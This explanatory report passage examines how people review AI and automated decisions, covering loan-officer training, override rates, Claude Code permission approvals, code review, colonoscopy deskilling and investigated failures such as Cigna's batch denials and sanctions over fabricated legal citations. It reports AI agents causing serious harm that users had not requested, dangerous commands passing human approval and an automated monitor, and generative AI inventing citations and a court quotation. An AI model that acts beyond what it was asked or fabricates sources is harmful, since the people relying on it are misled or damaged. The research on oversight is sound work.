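6. **Repeat.** Six weeks later, the bank tests him without notice by placing fictional applications among his real ones, as it does in its regular audit with seeded errors.

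After the 12 cases, the officer learns his detection rate and his false override rate. The bank also combines his confidence ratings from several sessions, because 12 are too few to show whether he is usually overconfident. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, estimating one person's calibration often takes 100 or more judgements.

The experiments support some of these steps more than others.

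| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Predict | Clerc and colleagues had pupils predict whether a prompt would work, but only as part of a whole workshop |
| Inspect | Part of the same workshop, so its separate effect is unknown |
| Check | Not tested as a routine; students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the study by Bahner and colleagues had earlier opened 89% of the relevant readings, against 49% for the others |
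| Record | Not tested; meant to address the problem of looking without noticing |
| Get feedback | Jones and colleagues changed how far people trusted an adviser, but did not teach them to check its claims |
| Repeat | Not tested after weeks; the French pupils' test came two days after their workshop |

Careful students may also have understood the system better, so the difference in the third row does not prove that checking more readings prevents mistakes. The recording step could also become mechanical, like the logs Bainbridge described, if an officer copied a date from the contract without thinking, so the trainer asks him to state whether the document supports the claim.

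The session may also be too slow for real work. Checking one decisive claim takes less time than checking all of them, but an officer who chooses the wrong claim can miss the mistake. Suppose the contract is secure but the AI has left out a large debt. An officer who checked only the contract would find no problem and approve a loan the firm cannot repay. Officers would still need the screen's list of documents that the draft does not cite.

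### How the bank could test the training

The bank can test whether the session works by training only half its officers at first. It chooses five officers by lot to take the session in January, while the other five wait. Both groups then review seeded errors and fictional applications with correct recommendations, mixed in with their real work.

This comparison would fill several gaps in the research. Most of the people in these experiments were students, pupils or members of the public, not staff reviewing their usual kind of case. The physicians with 20 hours of training were professionals, but they were not compared with untrained colleagues. No comparison between trained and untrained people covers more than a few days. The Berlin experiments, which produced some of the largest improvements, did not measure underreliance.

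The test would take the bank several months. Suppose untrained officers catch 60 per cent of seeded errors and the session raises this to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, the bank needs about 360 seeded errors in each group. If each officer reviews 20 a month, a group of five will take nearly four months. The bank would need longer than that, because it learns less from several decisions by the same officer than from the same number by different officers. Several banks could save time by running the same test and combining their results.

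Training can raise the detection rate and still increase the total number of mistakes if officers also override more correct AI output. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a session that raises detection by ten percentage points prevents ten more mistakes in every 1,000 applications. It reduces total mistakes only if officers' false override rate rises by less than about 1.1 points. In the Estonian study, that rate rose by nearly 18 points after a few minutes of reading.

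## Logs and surveys from workplaces

Unlike most experiments, workplace logs come from cases where a mistake could harm someone. Surveys can reach far more workplaces, but they depend on people knowing and admitting how they work.

### Override rates in public services

Public bodies have published few figures on how often staff override their tools, and most of those figures are old. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks in Polish employment offices changed the category their tool gave a job seeker in just under 1% of cases.

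Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse by a partner or former partner. Officers keep the automatic score 95 per cent of the time, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend, and about 100 staff called validators confirm or change the ratings. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that the validators' ratings match the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

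Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their tool much more often. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how they used the tool, a score that helps them decide which calls to investigate.

| System | Override rate | Period | What the rate covers | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling tool | Just under 1% | Early in its 2014–2019 run | Unemployed people's categories | Early statistics, reported by AlgorithmWatch |
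| VioGén | About 5% | 2014, and again in 2024 | Police risk scores | A 2014 study, Eticas and Spanish officials |
| RisCanvi | 5% or less | About 11 years after its launch | Inmates' risk ratings | An official's estimate |
| Allegheny hotline tool | 34% | August 2016 to December 2017 | Calls flagged for "mandatory" investigation | De-Arteaga and colleagues, from county records |

All four are statistical scoring tools and, unlike newer systems, don't summarise evidence or draft reasons. The override rates also cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the four workforces by diligence.

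Besides the low rate, there is some other evidence of rubber-stamping in Poland. The EDPS described pressure from managers, and AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. But this evidence doesn't show how many categories were wrong.

The VioGén figure may be one old measurement that people keep repeating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas relied on limited data. Officials gave about the same figure in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour barely changed in ten years, or nobody measured it again.

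Later violence does not show which VioGén scores were wrong either. According to The Star, Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8 per cent of women whom the system rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. But some women correctly rated at low risk will still be assaulted, so an assault does not prove that the officer should have raised the score. High scores are even harder to judge because they lead the police to protect the woman. Martínez Garay (2025) found in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a report by a University of Valencia team, that many high scores were not followed by violence, and thought that police protection was probably part of the reason.

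RisCanvi's accuracy data suggest how many errors could remain when validators agree with 95 per cent of its ratings. An official report from 2014 found that the tool had rated 77 per cent of inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 41 in every 100 ratings were wrong, nearly all of them too high. Validators who changed five ratings in 100 could have corrected at most five of those 41.

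This does not prove that the validators were careless. The prison service has since adjusted the tool to reduce false alarms, so its error rate may have fallen by the time Camps gave his estimate. The validators also had to predict the future, and may have had no better information than the tool used. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, more overrides could have kept more people in prison unnecessarily.

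### When the score was known to be wrong

Allegheny County is a rare case where researchers know which scores were wrong. From August 2016, its tool gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the county would later remove a child from home, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag. A worker could then decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

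The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool incorrect data, often a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with those the tool would have produced from correct data. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out those in which staff had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls, but only 57 per cent of those flagged wrongly. They therefore overrode 34 per cent of all flags and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden less than 34 per cent of the correct flags.

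Hotline staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families they visited, social workers opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15 per cent in the second. This suggests that hotline staff had recognised families who needed help, and had not merely guessed the correct score. Staff showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

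The staff took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards 71 per cent. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county could not afford more. Some overrides may therefore reflect a shortage of investigators more than disagreement with the score.

A score counts as wrong here only if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family, so the 43 per cent detection rate covers only data faults.

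De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well. The staff had information from the call that the tool lacked, and could look up the correct records themselves. The tool gave them only a number, so they couldn't read a summary instead of the records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether staff who started later would do as well, but the records end in 2017, so they can't be used to answer that question.

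### Approving an AI agent's actions

More recent logs come from AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article reported 93 per cent.

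Most commands are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A comparison with plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do, is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of plans. They may examine plans more closely than commands, but they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. That is less likely with a command that lists the files in a folder.

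To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which could not run. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's work on monitoring would predict this decline, though the testers were approving each command instead of watching a display.

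The test used seeded errors, so it comes much closer to measuring review than the 97 per cent figure does. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a file. Anthropic also did not publish a false override rate, so it is unclear whether the few testers who refused the dangerous command also refused safe ones.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, because it was promoting an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If people had reviewed the commands after auto mode, no more carefully than in the test, they would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

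Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is only weak support for the experiment's findings, because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

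As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

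Anthropic interprets the first change as a gradual build-up of trust, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier) also gives another possible explanation. The default setting required approval for each action, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had.

Neither figure shows whether experienced users supervise the agent better. These users have moved from checking actions in advance (human in the loop) to monitoring. They may interrupt more because they are more alert, or because they have to step in more often now that they don't check actions first.

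An organisation can therefore have an advisory-only rule on paper that staff have turned off in their settings. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission requests or told it not to ask again before running shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The 97 per cent figure excludes these approvals because it covers only the requests that still appear. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so users on those plans no longer approve each action unless they choose to.

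### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had the company's records of AI use and of 196,212 pull requests.

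| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Accepted into the program | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

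The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the number of pull requests also rose. If 89 per cent of pull requests had a human review in early 2025, 11 in every 100 had none. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. That is about a ninefold increase, even though people were reviewing more pull requests in total.

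Yet the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change, a common sign that something went wrong, fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If many serious faults that reviewers used to catch were now getting through, developers would probably have had to reverse more changes.

The stable revert rate is much weaker evidence that review had no value, or that it still worked as well as before. Suppose 10 per cent of pull requests used to contain a serious fault and reviewers stopped 40 per cent of those, so that six in every 100 pull requests got through with a fault. If AI reduced the share with a fault to 7.5 per cent but reviewers stopped only 20 per cent of those, the result would still be six in 100. The automated reviewers could also have caught faults that people now missed. The revert rate reflects all of these effects, so it cannot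 show how much the human reviewers contributed.

It also misses faults that nobody has found yet or that developers fix without reversing the original change. At the AI usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but a two-week window would miss faults that surfaced months later.

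The share of pull requests that were not accepted rose from 9 to 15 per cent, though He and colleagues call the acceptance rate essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of their own.

Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to be accepted after the first review. AI code can therefore get closer scrutiny than other code even when the company as a whole does less review.

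*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mainly AI developers. About 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for a group of contributors who show some of the heaviest signs of automation, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the tools were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

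In open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than pull requests from humans. Both findings can be true, because a few long discussions can raise the average even when most pull requests get no comments. Comments are also an uncertain measure of human attention, since automated reviewers wrote about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied.

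### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could overrule a faulty score partly because they knew how to work without one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, suggests that routine use of AI may weaken such skills in doctors. The study used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for finding polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The tool marks suspected polyps on the video while the doctor examines the patient.

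After the centres introduced the tool, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared only examinations without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

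The 19 doctors were experienced, so a beginner's failure to learn does not explain the result. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI or work without it, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 earlier, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have searched less carefully when they expected the tool to help. The result needs repeating, preferably with a group of doctors who do not use AI during the same months.

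If the skill really declined, the doctor would be a weaker check on the AI. When the tool fails to mark a polyp, the doctor can correct the mistake only by spotting the polyp unaided. Suppose the AI misses ten polyps and a doctor used to find four of them. If her unaided detection falls by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, she will find about three. Her results with the tool may still look good because it finds most polyps, so the decline could go unnoticed until the tool fails or is unavailable.

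This is another reason for the imaginary bank to have its loan officers assess some loan applications without AI, since their results with AI would not show how much of the skill was their own.

### What workers say about checking

Surveys can cover thinking that logs don't record. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) analyses 936 examples respondents gave of using it for work tasks, and their own reports of how much critical thinking each task involved.

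People who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey did not measure the quality of their work, so it cannot show whether people trusted the AI most where it was wrong, which would be worrying. Someone who thinks less about an email that the AI can reliably write may be relying on it appropriately. The survey also does not prove that confidence caused the difference, because easy tasks could both raise confidence in the AI and require less thought.

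Its findings on self-confidence also seem to conflict with the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checking experiment. A confident worker may think harder about the AI's answer and still reach the wrong conclusion, or may remember thinking harder than she did.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, asked directly about unchecked use in a much larger survey. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 66 per cent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. In response to a separate question, 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

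These are shares of people, not of tasks, so an employee who once used an unchecked translation of a lunch menu could count towards the 66 per cent, as could one who never checks anything. Some people may also have been unwilling to admit it. The 56 per cent is also more likely to be too low because people can report only the mistakes they know about.

Only 47 per cent of employees said they had received AI training, and 40 per cent said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Employees could report only what they knew of, so some workplaces may have had a policy that staff had never seen, but such a policy would be unlikely to improve anyone's checking. The training figure includes training of any kind, even an hour on writing prompts, which would not help a reviewer notice that an AI had misread a contract.

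These answers are now almost two years old, and AI use has spread quickly since. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI daily. This figure measures use, and daily users may check AI output either more or less than the people Gillespie and colleagues questioned.

### Comparing the surveys with the logs

None of these studies compared people's accounts of how they checked a particular output with a log of what they did. The logs and surveys also come mostly from different occupations, so any comparison between them is rough.

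Surveys and logs both suggest that people use AI output without checking it. Two-thirds of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and by April 2026 about a third of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study had no human review. People may also choose which work to check closely. Lee and colleagues found that people reported less critical thinking when they trusted the AI with a task, and Claude Code users approve almost every routine command but reject many plans.

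The agreement does not extend to how well people check. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. A survey could not have found this, because people who believe they have read a request properly will say so. The log would show only that they clicked "approve". But a code reviewer who approves a change without comment may have spent half an hour reading it carefully.

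The imaginary bank could narrow this gap by choosing decisions at random, asking officers immediately afterwards which documents they had used, and comparing their answers with its log. If an officer said he had relied on the baker's letter about the roadworks but the log showed he had never opened it, the bank would know his account was unreliable.

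## Investigated failures

Courts and official inquiries can sometimes find out how a person reviewed a case even when the log shows only an approval. Their findings are much stronger evidence than the allegations in a lawsuit, and some of the best-known lawsuits are still undecided.

| Case | What the person had to do | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's bulk denials | A doctor signs each denial | Internal records seen by journalists; lawsuit undecided |
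| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | A physician makes each denial | Disputed claims; lawsuit undecided |
| The Home Office's IPIC tool | An official accepts or rejects each recommendation | Training materials; no known ruling on a complaint |
| Dutch childcare benefits | An official reviews flagged applications | Findings by a parliamentary inquiry and a regulator |
| Fabricated citations | A lawyer answers for each court filing | Court judgments |
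| Deloitte Australia's report | The firm answers for its advice | A corrected report and a partial refund |
| Patriot and Aegis missile systems | A crew identifies targets or confirms an attack | Military investigations |

### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses software called PxDx to flag claims for tests and treatments that the company's rules do not cover for the patient's diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signs the denial. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to the internal records they saw, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

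At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Some of the reviews could have been careful, but not many. Spending two minutes on each of 3,000 claims would have used all 100 hours and left no time for the other 297,000.

The plaintiffs suing Cigna argue that California law required a doctor to examine each claim individually. According to the journalists, Cigna's software lacked a simple control to stop a doctor from releasing many denials at once. The imaginary bank removed its bulk approval button for this reason.

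Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and does not use AI. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. Applying a fixed rule may need little medical judgement if a treatment is never covered for a certain condition. But a patient's file may contain a second diagnosis that justifies the treatment, and a doctor can't find it without opening the file.

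No court has decided whether the reviews were lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue, but found that the patients had not yet alleged enough facts to support a claim for benefits (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients had no standing, or legal right, to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Patients who receive a denial letter may be unable to tell whether the software handled their claim. On 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

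### Pressure to follow a forecast at UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a case against UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

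UnitedHealth's insurance documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs claim that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help set the date of the next review, though the company says their clinical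 judgement determines the schedule.

Even on this account, the forecast can affect when someone asks whether a patient's coverage should end. A patient expected to leave on day 17 may come up for review sooner than one expected to leave on day 25. The physician could then judge the case independently but would not have chosen the timing of the review.

The plaintiffs' more serious claim concerns the coordinators. Managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, according to internal documents that the news site STAT described and InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the 2023 target risked discipline.

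For a single 17-day stay, 1 per cent is about four hours. Across 100 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, the target would allow 17 extra days in total. Two patients who each needed nine extra days would exceed that, unless others went home earlier than forecast. If managers did enforce such a target, coordinators who used their authority to approve longer stays could be penalised for it.

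The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. The company must also produce documents from its AI Review Board about the board's oversight of nH Predict, but not the source code or the medical guidelines behind the tool.

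The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the software naviHealth runs, nH Predict. This finding supports the plaintiffs' suspicion but does not establish what caused the rise, because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

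The widely repeated "90 per cent error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the 9,980 denials that were not appealed were wrong, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

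Private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals, so insurers reversed at least 9.6 per cent of all denials. Some reversals may have depended on new evidence, so not all of them show that the first reviewer was careless.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for advance approvals in May 2023. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action (Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)).

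### Reasons for rejecting, but not for accepting

Officials who use the Home Office's IPIC tool reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. According to Privacy International, the training materials also show that officials have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. If wrongful enforcement is a worse mistake than failing to enforce, the longer period should apply to acceptances.

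The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because an official must still enter the action in the main casework system. This step gives the official another chance to notice a mistake if they look at the case again instead of copying the recommendation across.

The records may contain mistakes too. Privacy International reports that thousands of people had entries with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who checks a recommendation only against the same faulty entry will find that they match, and would need the person's original documents to discover the error.

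Every year the Home Office also checks a random sample of data from the tool's features and rules. The check, as the Home Office described it to the ICO, tests the tool but not whether officials notice its errors. The reasons officials record could provide some evidence of that, but lawyers for affected migrants, quoted by Privacy International, say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. A migrant who wants to challenge such a decision can't tell what the official considered.

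In August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review may be so limited that some decisions count as solely automated. The group had reported no outcome by May 2026. The ICO's 2024 decision in the Home Office's favour was about freedom of information, so it did not settle this complaint. Nobody has published figures on how many wrong recommendations officials accept.

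### Flags without explanations in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to score applications, and officials had to review those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about the reasons for a score.

The Dutch tax authority's model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official who knew this could have questioned a high score, but one who saw only the score might have assumed the system had found something suspicious. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

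Officials also had little room to be lenient. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they had failed to pay even a small part of their own childcare costs. The highest administrative court supported that reading until 2019. An official who recognised that a mistake was trivial could therefore bill the family for tens of thousands of euros anyway.

In 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each. The model was only part of the scandal, since many families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency. An explanation of the model's scores would not have helped those families.

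Reviewing cases one at a time can also hide a pattern. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran branches of the UK Post Office. The software did not use AI, but officials accepted its figures despite substantial evidence of errors. One branch manager stealing money is plausible, but hundreds appearing to do so at once should have made someone suspect the software. At the imaginary bank, spotting such a pattern would be the system owner's job, because a loan officer sees only his own cases.

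### Citations that nobody looked up

Lawyers who file false citations usually have the legal training and access to case databases they need to catch the mistake, and full authority to change the document. Looking up a case takes a few minutes.

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales ruled on two such failures in a judgment known as *Ayinde*. In the first, which arose from a dispute over housing for a homeless man, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the opposing lawyers said they could not find the cases, the claimant's lawyers treated the problem as minor. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, but the court rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either deliberately included false citations or used generative AI.

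In the second case, a solicitor filed research that his client had done with AI tools. Of its 45 citations, 18 referred to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had left the legal research to his client, who was depending on him for legal expertise.

The barrister and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000. The court referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators, and wanted her regulator to consider how she had been trained and supervised. It also concluded that guidance on AI was not enough alone, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure lawyers followed it.

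*Johnson v. Dunn*, an American case from July 2025, shows how little a firm's policy can do if nobody has the specific job of checking. Butler Snow, a large law firm, had a policy on AI and had warned its lawyers about the risks, but one of them used ChatGPT to find extra citations for motions that a colleague had drafted. Some of the citations were false. He did not check them, and neither did the colleague or the senior lawyer whose name was also on the documents.

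The federal judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought that fines and embarrassment had not deterred other lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, because she considered its precautions reasonable.

When three people sign a document, a check can become less likely if each assumes that someone else has done it. A signature covers the whole document, so it doesn't show who opened which source. A firm could fix this by having one person look up every citation and record the page that supports it. This would fail if that person copied page numbers from the AI's draft, so a second lawyer would need to open a few randomly chosen sources.

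These lawyers could have found the errors, so they were not in a moral crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a system they could not control. Sanctioning them is easier to justify than punishing a referee who had three minutes to review a five-hour hearing. Their clients had no such control but still risked delay, extra costs and a weaker case.

Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report that cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report examined a computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

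The government department said the report's main findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers of the first version could not have known which conclusions rested on real sources. The refund covered only part of the price, so it gives other firms a fairly weak financial reason to check more carefully.

In both *Johnson v. Dunn* and the Deloitte case, an outsider caught the AI's mistakes. The opposing lawyers in *Johnson* looked for the cited cases because they had to answer the motions, and they had every reason to point out that they could not find them. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the Deloitte report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, and he knew the field well enough to doubt the reference before looking it up. The people who produced the documents could have made the same checks, but nothing in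 their work required them to open the sources.

### Patriot, Aegis and the effect of doctrine

Military history shows how an organisation can teach people to rely too much or too little on similar equipment. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. In their most automatic modes, both can fire without human input unless a person stops them. In other modes, a person must approve each attack.

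Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army encouraged crews to trust Patriot. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews a reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system twice misidentified aircraft from the American-led coalition as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on the wrong target. This arrangement met the definition of a human in the loop, but the crews lacked the training and time to question an identification.

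The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that a series of human and technical failures had combined, and that the operating rules, displays and software did not suit the mission. Instructions designed for a heavy missile attack were dangerous in skies full of friendly aircraft. The board called for giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

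The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a target with Aegis, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

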